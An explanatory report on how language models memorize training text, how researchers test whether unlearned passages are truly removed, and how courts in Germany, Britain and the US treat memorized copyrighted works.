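The theorems also don't show that accuracy depends on memorizing repeated text more fully than text that occurs once, since further copies of a page add no information. Language models mostly reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, but this extra memorization comes from the way training works.

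The theorems predict a loss of facts that appear in only one document, which fits the results for VaultGemma. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that doesn't memorize rare features may also lose some ability to combine them in new ways.

### Sorting weights by how many inputs use them

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether memorized text can be separated from abilities in a trained model. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss rises very sharply in some direction because a small change is enough to stop the model from reciting it, but that direction differs from passage to passage.

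Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and zero for the rest. The average curvature over all the texts is 1 for the first direction and only 0.1 for the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore the ones few inputs use, and deleting them should remove recitation first.

1. The researchers ran OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g coming back from its output.
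2. They averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ and found the main directions of each: vⱼ with strength μⱼ for the activations, and uᵢ with strength λᵢ for the gradients. The curvature of a pair of directions is roughly λᵢ × μⱼ.
3. They rewrote W as a sum of pieces, Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, one for each pair.
4. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

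They did this in three of the model's 32 layers, and only in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorized texts, although they used some memorized texts to choose the layers.

The tests used about 500 web passages and 512 historical quotations that the model could recite. For comparison, the team applied Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that uses a set of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. All results are percentages.

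| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
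| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The curvature edit preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied text, but it harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model kept common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its score on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs activate.

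The lost facts are weaker evidence of entanglement than they seem, because the edit deletes the parts of the model that few inputs use. Those parts include rare facts, whether or not recitation depends on them. Balanced Subnet, a narrower edit, stopped 94% of the web recitations and lost only 1.4 points on trivia. However, it left most of the quotations in place, since it had not trained on them, and it often replaced a memorized passage with nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over. In this comparison, the broader edit lost many more facts than the narrower one. Both edits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to about 23.

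The curvature explanation isn't fully established either. A cruder edit, which drops the weakest components of the weight matrices without using the loss, did about as well as the curvature edit on this model. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit was clearly better at removing quotations, leaving 27.7% of them compared with 39.6% for the cruder edit.

The curvature edit removed nearly all the memorized wrong labels from an image classifier trained with a tenth of its labels scrambled, and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. Nothing was lost with those labels because they were noise, but the facts in a language model's training data are mostly true and worth keeping. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that, of the tasks studied, memorization affects factual question answering most, and that the effect grows with model size.

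### Better models memorize more easily

The strongest experimental case against separating verbatim memory from general ability is a 2024 study by Huang, Yang and Potts, which the Stanford AI Lab describes on its blog. They took copies of Pythia saved at different points in its training and trained each one further on two datasets, which were identical except that one included a chosen passage at regular intervals. Later copies, which were better at language in general, memorized more of the passage. Passages with the words in random order were harder to memorize.

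The team then traced how a model recites the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which ends "thank you very much". They replaced the model's internal states for the prompt, one at a time, with states from an unrelated prompt, and checked which later words changed. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley, but "much" depended only on the words just before it. The model may therefore store only some words of a passage and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of English. A prompt about "Mr and Mrs Weasley" produced the same ending, so the model also stores something more abstract than a string of tokens.

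The researchers conclude that verbatim memorization is "fundamentally intertwined" with general ability. Their experiments support the claim that a model that is good at English needs to store less of a passage to reproduce it, but they don't show that the model needs the passage to be good at English.

The study also shows that tests can misclassify ability as memorization. Pythia 6.9B correctly continued a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data, but so did an earlier version that had not yet been trained on the list. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* warns that a model can assign a text unusually high probability because it learned reusable patterns, as well as because it was trained on that text. A method that eliminated all these unusually high probabilities would also damage predictions based on reusable patterns.

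### Adding pressure to memorize

If ability depended on verbatim storage, more storage might be expected to bring more ability. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tested this by training otherwise identical models with the loss

(1 − α) × L_ordinary + α × L_sharp

L_sharp is the usual loss, computed after multiplying the model's raw scores by ten. If the true token's score is 0.5 below the only other candidate's, the ordinary loss is about 1 and the sharp loss about 5, so training pushes the model much harder toward certainty. The researchers mixed 50 questions and their answers from each of five benchmarks into the training data, and held back 950 questions from each.

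Across six models of 82 million to 27 billion parameters, accuracy on questions seen in training always rose with α. For the largest model, raising α from 0 to 1 added about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. The smallest model, for example, went from 43.6% to 43.1% on a school science test. However, the models' text became more repetitive.

So a model can memorize more without gaining general ability. This doesn't show that reducing memorization would leave general ability intact, because α only adds to the pressure to memorize that ordinary training already exerts. Zhang and Emami do not claim to have cleanly separated memorization from other abilities. The seen questions also had little to do with the unseen ones, so even on Feldman's account, storing the answers to the seen questions would not have helped the model answer the unseen ones.

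### Whether located parts stay in place

Deleting memorized text from the weights requires finding it, and papers differ on where it is. Merullo and colleagues edited late layers of OLMo 2, while *Don't Forget!* found the important parameters mostly in the lower layers of Pythia. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads also suppresses recitation. Recitation probably needs many parts of the model to work together, so stopping it by changing one part doesn't prove that the text was stored there.

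Fine-tuning may also change which parts of a model carry out a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly mapped the components used for a given task. The attention components changed a great deal, even for a task the model already did well. The feed-forward components, which earlier research associates with stored knowledge, changed much less.

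They then tested whether such a map is useful for further training. On arithmetic, updating only the 800 components that the map identified worked no better than updating 800 chosen at random. For unlearning hazardous biology, the mapped components had a small advantage. The model got 73.6% of the questions wrong when only those components were updated, compared with 71.6% for random components and 68.5% when all parameters could change.

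*Navigating by Old Maps* didn't study memorized passages. If they behave like other stored knowledge, a map of where the model stores them should stay accurate for longer than a map of a skill. A developer would still do better to locate and delete the passages after all other training, since post-training could change where they are stored.

### What would settle it

The closest to a fair comparison so far is between the 8-billion-parameter goldfish model and a matching model trained normally, which scored about the same on benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and school science, and the theorems predict losses among rare facts. Memorization sinks also preserved models' general ability to predict text, but this has been shown only in small models.

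A decisive experiment would train three models at the scale of the best current ones, on the same text in the same order. One would use ordinary training and one a method of prevention. The third would use ordinary training without the protected works, to show how much those works contribute in the first place. The developer would also plant invented facts and passages at random, some once and some hundreds of times, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*. All three models would go through the same post-training before the tests:

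- **Facts:** questions answered from memory, grouped by how many training documents state the answer.
- **Quotation:** protected and public-domain passages scored separately and with near-copies counted, because losing the Gettysburg Address is a cost and losing a protected page is the aim.
- **Reasoning:** problems that supply every fact they need, with arithmetic scored separately, since the curvature edit harmed arithmetic and spared logic.

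The tests would have to be large. With 1,000 questions and about 70% correct answers, two equally good models typically differ by about two points by chance, which is as large as many of the effects in dispute. With 10,000 questions, they differ by about 0.6 points. Training smaller models several times would show how much of any remaining difference comes from the randomness of training.

If the protected model recited the works no more than the third model did but still knew the rare facts in them, then wording and knowledge can be separated. If strengthening the prevention reduced recitation and knowledge of rare facts together, then wording and knowledge would be linked at least for facts, even if the model could still reason.

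## Whether suppressed text is gone or only hidden

A test that counts recitations can show that a model has stopped reciting a book, but the book may still be in its weights. Saying that a model no longer reproduces a text can mean that people who aren't looking for the text don't receive it. It can also mean that someone who deliberately tries to extract it fails, or that nobody could recover it from the weights, even by training the model further. Supporters of the various methods make different claims:

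| Approach | Strongest claim | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filters, trained refusals | Rare in ordinary use | Unusual requests and altered copies can get through |
| ParaPO | Rare in ordinary use | The model prefers other wording but still holds the original |
| Anchored Decoding | Resists deliberate effort | The bound covers one reply at a time, and the risky model's weights stay the same |
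| SCOPE, information bottleneck | Resists deliberate effort | Anyone with the original weights can leave the protection out |
| Obliviate, Whiteout | Resists deliberate effort | A new answer doesn't prove that the weights have lost the old one |
| Memorization sinks, switched off for one source | Resists deliberate effort | The sinks remain in the weights |
| Memorization sinks, deleted | Gone from the weights | Copies and quotations with other identifiers |
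| Goldfish loss | Never fully stored in the weights | Near-copies, short strings and easily guessed words |
| Differential privacy | Never stored in the weights | Text that many training sequences share |

### What models copy without being pushed

The conversation logs from the OpenAI litigation suggest that copying is rare in ordinary use, but the experts searched them only for the plaintiffs' works. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies three models whose training data is entirely public, so it could search their output for text copied from any part of that data. Its framework, PropMe, compares how much a model copies when the prompt doesn't push it to copy with how much it copies when given a real prefix from its training data.

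The models were Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on text from the Common Pile; DFM Decoder, which is Comma after another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters. Each received five kinds of prompt:

- nothing except the marker that opens a document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by volunteers
- a sentence from a source the model had never seen, chosen to resemble its training data
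- the first 50 tokens of a training document

The researchers discarded any sentence that occurred in the training data, because it would have acted as a training prefix. They collected 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt and searched the whole corpus for matches. The table gives the percentage of continuations containing a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data. DFM Decoder appears twice because they checked it against both of its corpora.

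| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| DFM Decoder, Danish text | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 3, its own corpus | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

The models copied little after natural sentences. In three of the four rows, they copied about as much or more with no prompt as they did after training prefixes. In the fourth, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish, so its output had little chance of matching the English corpus.

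To compare two settings, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score,

f_p / (f_p + f_c)

where f_p is the amount of copying without a training prefix and f_c the amount with one. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. One of their measures of copying is near-verbatim recall, roughly the share of an output's words that closely follow a matching training document. For Comma this was 0.0291 after training prefixes and 0.0023 after everyday sentences, so the score is 0.0023 / (0.0023 + 0.0291) ≈ 0.07. With no prompt, recall was 0.0353 and the score 0.55. Because the score is a ratio, a remedy that cut copying to a hundredth in both settings would leave it unchanged, so it has to be read alongside the raw amounts.

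Most of the long matches without a prompt were licences, code and templates. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 inspected outputs were code. Excluding code, 8.7% of its unprompted outputs contained a long match, compared with 6.3% of its outputs after training prefixes. Repetition in the corpus doesn't account for all the long matches either. Counting only passages whose opening occurs once in the corpus, Comma produced a long match in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs after training prefixes.

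The comparison between Comma and DFM Decoder also shows that ordinary further training is a poor eraser. After 30 billion more tokens, the share of long matches after Common Pile prefixes fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. (A third of the new training text came from the Common Pile, which probably refreshed some of what the model had memorized.)

None of the three models had been through post-training, so the results may not apply to chatbots. No prompt named a book or its author without quoting the book, though such requests are common.

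### Production systems and unlearned models

The Stanford study that Rijo describes, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), recovered long near-verbatim passages of copyrighted books from four companies' systems, although most attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can restore recall that post-training had suppressed. For Llama 3.1 405B, it restored most of the text that the original model could recite but the instruction-following version could not.

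Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the second study's headline figures of 85% to 90% recovered for some books. The count includes matches as short as five words, although the usual minimum is about 37, and the prompts may have supplied some of the matching words. In 24 of the 243 results, the count put the reproduced share of a book at 20% to 51%, even though no match to the passage under test was longer than 20 words. But Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, and agrees that further training can reveal memorized text. The dispute is therefore about how much text the models had kept, and post-training still can't support a claim that the text has left the weights.

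*SoK* (2025), a review, concludes that current unlearning methods also tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that the knowledge can return after later training on other data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark that includes news articles, supposedly forgotten information came back after a small number of training steps. Unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to another, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). *LACUNA* (2026) found no earlier work that checked whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the data.

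Selective gradient masking controls, during training, where a model stores knowledge. When researchers retrained the model on biology, this method kept the knowledge suppressed much better than conventional unlearning did.

### Why one clean result is weak evidence

Many tests of unlearning use only greedy sampling. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k random replies. If each reply has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 64 replies reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%. Almost every unlearning method they tested scored worse as k grew. Their method repeatedly samples the model and adds the most revealing replies to the material it has to forget. The resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 replies about invented authors.

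Tests for exact copies can also miss near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After a certain prefix, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. Two slightly altered versions account for another 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of a near-verbatim copy is at least 35.8%. The most probable continuation is one of the altered versions, so a test that requires an exact match under greedy sampling would record no memorization. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of passages when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too.

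The result also depends on where the prompt starts. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was prompted with the first 50 tokens of each of the 500 excerpts it had been trained on 128 times. It reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of them. Recall fell sharply when the prompt started further into the excerpt. The text before a prefix also affects the result, though *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) finds that the effect is much smaller for prefixes of 128 tokens than for prefixes of 32.

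Most tests measure only whether the output reproduces the true continuation of the prefix. In the PropMe experiments, 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs prompted with a prefix from a training document reproduced that document's next 50 tokens, but 9.0% to 13.6% contained a long match to text somewhere in the corpus.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A test can also indicate memorization where there is none. Reisizadeh and colleagues include a question about which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy sampling, but each gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries. That number isn't hard to guess, and the retrained model, which serves as the benchmark's example of successful forgetting, also produced it.

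In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compare text that a model may have trained on with similar text that it can't have. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so good guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.02%.

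For a single passage, they rank its probability among those of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 unseen passages score as high as the protected passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A small p is evidence that the model memorized the protected passage. If p is large, the model may still have memorized it in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out.

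The same approach separates what a model has stored from what someone could get out by prompting. The comparison text for *The Da Vinci Code* was a recent book by the same author, with its quotations from older works removed. Its highest-scoring passage showed how probable a passage can be just by being predictable. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages that scored higher than this one, but only 12.3% lay in passages that someone could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. A remedy could reduce the 12.3% to zero and still leave a measurable imprint of most of the book. Measuring that imprint requires the true text, so finding it doesn't show that someone without the book could reconstruct the text.

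### What a removal test would have to include

Looking for hidden text by training a model further may itself teach the model the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy improved on questions about other invented authors it had never read about, apparently because the question set contained patterns that gave answers away. Prompts can also carry answers. The researchers estimate that a specially optimized 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and that the correct answers obtained with one such prompt amounted to about 1,430 bits.

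They recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model, not only multiple-choice questions. A credible test of removal would also need:

1. **Planted text.** The developer plants invented passages, as in *Hubble*, along with long random numbers, which nobody can guess.
2. **A reference model.** A second model trains on the same data without the planted text.
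3. **Varied attempts.** Testers draw many samples from prompts of different lengths, starting points and languages, and count near-copies. They also let the model write without a prompt and search the whole corpus for matches.
4. **Probabilities as well as outputs.** The planted passages should be no more probable under the protected model than under the reference.
5. **Further training.** Both models receive the same additional training, on text unrelated to the planted passages, and then repeat the tests. If recall returns only in the protected model, the text was hidden. If both models improve equally, the test taught them.

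The number of planted passages limits what a test can establish when none of them comes out. With 1,000 passages, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Outsiders can't train the reference model for a finished commercial model, so newer books by the same authors are the best available substitute.

The existing methods have passed only parts of such a test. Selective gradient masking resisted relearning, but it was tested on a whole subject rather than the wording of a text. Deleting memorization sinks left some trace of the repeated stories, and the evidence for the goldfish loss comes mainly from measuring how much wording the model's output shares with the training text. Only differential privacy offers a proof instead, but the proof is strong only for text that appears in one or a few training sequences.

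## What has to be prevented, from exact copies to storage itself

Before testing whether a text is gone from a model, a developer has to decide what would count as finding it. Most methods so far aim to stop long word-for-word copies, which a program can detect. Copyright is broader, because a retelling can infringe without sharing one long phrase with the original, and a German court has held that a model can infringe simply by containing a work.

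### How long a match has to be

Copilot's filter looked for matches of about 150 characters, MemFree for ten tokens and BloomScrub for 50 characters. Extraction studies usually require about 37 words, because they need a match too long to be a coincidence. Lemley and Cooper report that the probability of a model producing a passage from a comparable book it was not trained on, such as a later book in the same series, was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A model that produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts has therefore almost certainly memorized it.

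A filter, by contrast, is meant to stop copies that might infringe, and US law sets no fixed length at which copying becomes infringement. Copying infringes if it takes more than a trivial amount of the author's protected expression, and a small part of a work can be enough. A fixed length limit also gives short works too little protection. Thirty-seven words are 0.04% of a 100,000-word novel but 18.5% of a 200-word song lyric. A limit based only on the share of the work gives long works too little protection, since 1% of the novel is 1,000 words. A sensible rule would probably combine the two, but then the filter would have to identify where each work begins and ends.

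The match doesn't have to be exact either. When Lemley and Cooper compared Llama 3.1 70B's version of the first Harry Potter book with a British edition, most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American usage. A test that required identical strings would have ended the match at many of these differences, although no court would care about them.

### Text a model should still reproduce

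People sometimes need exact wording from a model. A software licence with one word changed is a different licence, and a paraphrased statute may mislead whoever relies on it. Reproducing public-domain poems, or short quotations in a review, is also legitimate. Lemley and Cooper add that models often memorize the standard copyright notice printed in many books, and that repeating it does not infringe copyright.

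A raw count of long matches therefore overstates the legal problem. In the PropMe experiments, most of the long passages that models produced without a prompt were licences, code and templates. ParaPO made the opposite error by removing famous quotations along with protected text. Even scoring the two groups separately can't settle every case, because the same paragraph may be lawful when quoted in a critical essay but infringing on its own.

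### Plot, characters and style

A story can infringe if it follows another's events in the same order with recognizably the same characters, even if every sentence is new. CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests for both literal and non-literal copying. It found that the amount of copying varies with how specific the prompt is and how long the output is.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built a more detailed test around EU law, called PSALM. It uses a language model as the judge:

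1. The judge receives the original and the new text.
2. It compares them on one feature at a time. For plot, there are six features, including the chain of events, the conflicts and the turning points. The judge gives each feature one of five labels, from clearly different to nearly identical.
3. It weighs these labels and picks an overall score for plot of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. A specific chain of events counts most. Functions that many stories share count least, because they are closest to stock material that nobody owns.
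4. It does the same for writing style, narrative voice, characters, scenes and the fictional world.
5. Four further evaluations estimate whether parody, pastiche, quotation or the use of stock elements could excuse the similarity.

Scharrenberg and Sun applied this to Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on translations of historical Dutch literature. Fine-tuning raised similarity on every dimension relevant to infringement. An unlearning method then reduced it substantially but left detectable traces of style.

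The instruction-tuned models already showed some stylistic similarity before they had seen those texts, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of a model that never trained on the work. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights by judgement and say that legal experts still have to check how the scores relate to infringement. Their reading of the law is also broad, because copyright protects expression but not ideas, and a general writing style is close to the boundary between the two.

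Methods that act on tokens do little to prevent this kind of copying. The goldfish loss makes one string of words unlikely, but the same plot can be told in many other ways, and the probability can move to a paraphrase. ParaPO trains the model to prefer paraphrases, and BloomScrub rewrites quotations as paraphrases. If the new version follows the original sentence by sentence, the developer may only have replaced an obvious copy with one that is harder to detect.

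Near access-freeness does better in theory, because its bound applies to any set of outputs, including every possible retelling of a story. But a safe model is much more likely to produce the same plot than the same page of prose. Suppose a story depends on five choices, and the safe model has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one the same way. Its chance of matching all five is 1 in 3.2 million. A budget of 22 bits lets the protected system multiply that chance by up to 4.2 million, so the bound no longer limits how often the system reproduces the plot. Even a budget of 100 bits could still rule out an exact copy of a page.

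Deleting memorization sinks might remove a plot, since sinks collect whatever is specific to one source. But the plots of popular books also appear in reviews, summaries and fan fiction. Scharrenberg and Sun cite work by Jia and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can pass standard unlearning tests and still reproduce material derived from the unlearned work, such as fan fiction. Removing the plot also conflicts with the purpose of training on the book. A model that can answer questions about a novel's plot has enough information to retell it, so to prevent retellings the developer has to control how the model uses that information.

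### Who decides which text is protected

Texts don't come with reliable labels showing whether they are protected. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized much of George Orwell's *1984*, according to Lemley and Cooper. Orwell died in 1950, so the novel is out of copyright in Britain and the EU, where protection lasts for 70 years after an author's death. In the United States it stays in copyright until the end of 2044. An operator that uses a single set of weights in both markets has to follow the stricter rule everywhere or apply different rules to different users.

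Sometimes only a court can decide whether a work is protected. When the Munich Regional Court ruled on the music generator Suno in July 2026, it first had to decide this for each of six compositions. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the judges listened to the tracks, read expert opinions from both sides and then relied on their own musical judgement. For one song, "Mambo No. 5", the claim covered only the arranger's rights in the chorus.

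Rights holders in the EU can opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections that EU law otherwise allows. But these opt-outs often apply to a website instead of a work. The Munich court found several on YouTube, including an instruction to crawlers and a ban on scraping in the terms of use. A copy of the same recording on another site might not have these restrictions. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court expected the developer to show where it had obtained each work and whether restrictions applied there. Developers therefore need to record the source of each work.

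Searching a finished model for memorized works takes a lot of computing time. Lemley and Cooper say that one project used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection Meta used to train its Llama models. At that rate, testing all of Books3 would take around a thousand years on one GPU, and Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data.

The goldfish loss, differential privacy and memorization sinks don't require a list of protected works, but they limit reproduction of a statute as much as that of a new novel. Output filters and Obliviate can target only protected works, but someone has to list them. A developer could instead apply a general method to everything except a list of texts that the model may reproduce, such as statutes, standard licences and old books. Omitting a text from that list would leave the model unable to quote it, which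 is less serious than the lawsuit that may follow if a work is missing from a list of protected ones.

### Text from the web or the user

A chatbot can also reproduce an article it has fetched from the web or one a user pasted into the prompt. This copying doesn't depend on memorization, so no change to the training loss or to where the weights store training data prevents it. Removing the general ability to copy from a prompt would be a poor remedy, because quoting a contract or correcting an essay requires that ability.

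Anchored Decoding doesn't stop this copying either. An output filter is better suited because the operator already has the fetched page and can compare the reply with it, without indexing the whole training set.

The distinction matters in court. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The objection to reproducing fetched pages would apply even if the model had memorized nothing.

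### The Munich rulings

The broadest target is storage itself. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, has won two cases on this point before the same court.

The first, in November 2025, concerned the lyrics of nine songs and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. The court compared the original lyrics with what ChatGPT produced after simple prompts. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have come out by chance and concluded that the models contained them. The court treated their presence in the models as a reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters hold only probability values. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

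The court that ruled against Suno applied the same reasoning to music. GEMA's staff entered each song's lyrics, title and style but gave no instructions about melody or harmony. Some songs took only a few attempts to reproduce recognizably, but "Big in Japan" took 124 and "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176. The court still found that the model contained all the works. The model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, and only the separate step that picks from them is random. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which holds a song even though the encoding has discarded some detail. The match didn't have to be exact, because a recognizable adaptation stored in physical form also counts as a reproduction.

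GEMA did lose one claim because of the 176 attempts. German law gives authors the right to control whether a work is made available at a time the user chooses, and a user who may have to try 176 times can't choose the time. The court found instead that Suno had infringed a more general right to communicate works to the public.

Suno also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court answered that keeping the work in the parameters goes beyond analysing it, and that training on protected works falls outside the exception if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology. But it also wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data." Prevention at source could therefore help developers legally, because one who could show that a model had not memorized its training works would have a better claim to the exception. It would not have helped Suno, which had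 no lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to copy them.

Suno trained its models in the United States, so the court applied US fair-use law to the training. On market harm, it pointed out that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month, so even one copy per 176 prompts would have a significant effect. That arithmetic is weak because the figure of 176 came from people entering the full lyrics of a particular song, and most visitors presumably do something else. Copying was far rarer in the ChatGPT logs, where users asked for whatever they liked. The court had better evidence in the online tutorials showing how to make covers of famous songs with Suno.

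Some lawyers think the court has misunderstood the technology. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the OpenAI ruling stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended meaning and undermines the exception for text and data mining. Neither ruling is final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending before a higher court in Munich, and The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported in early September that Suno still had time to appeal.

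### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English court had reached the opposite conclusion a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy", but the judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this. She wrote that training alters the weights, but "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

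The two courts disagree less than it seems, because they ruled on different kinds of models and different evidence. Smith considered an image model, and a training image usually has only a small effect on the weights. The Munich judges had specific songs that the models had reproduced. A British court that saw Llama 3.1 70B reproduce a novel might find that this model does store a work.

Getty has permission to appeal. It argues, according to Tobitt (2025), that something can be an infringing copy under the British statute without containing an actual copy. If this argument succeeds, preventing memorization would not be enough to make a model lawful in Britain.

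### Fair use in the United States

US courts have not yet decided whether a model that memorizes a work is a copy of it. They have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it trained on. The main dispute is about fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying depending on how a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

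In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge relied partly on the absence of copied books in the model's outputs and said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. Anthropic later settled a separate claim over pirated books for about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

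A Delaware judge rejected fair use the same year in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which concerned a legal research tool built to compete with the plaintiff's. An appeals court has since ruled in the case, in September 2026.

The California rulings leave open what happens when a model does reproduce the works. The New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft raises that question. Both companies have asked the judge to rule without a trial that their training was fair use, and the US government supports them. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* describes the publishers' opposition. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Besides damages, The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

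### A test based on effort

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach: a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.)

They start from the Copyright Act, which defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, and says that a work is fixed when the object embodies it with the author's authority. Taken literally, this means an unauthorized copy isn't a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have ignored this problem, but because of it they can't decide from the text alone whether a model is a copy.

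They then compare models with older technology. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but the user has to type in the whole book to get it out. To open a stored file, the user needs only its name. Llama 3.1 70B is closer to the stored file, because a short opening passage is enough to make it produce the first Harry Potter book. But thousands of attempts produced no significant part of the novel *Sandman Slim*, so they see no copy of that book in the model.

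It is harder to say whether a model contains a copy of a work that comes out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one reply in 1,000 is a copy, nobody would say that the model contained the other 999, so Lemley and Cooper doubt that it contained the copied one. But they note that each of the other replies may have had a chance of one in 100 million, which would make the memorized text 100,000 times as likely as any of them. They still think a court would probably find no copy. A model that takes 176 attempts to reproduce a song could therefore be found to contain a copy in Munich but not in the United States.

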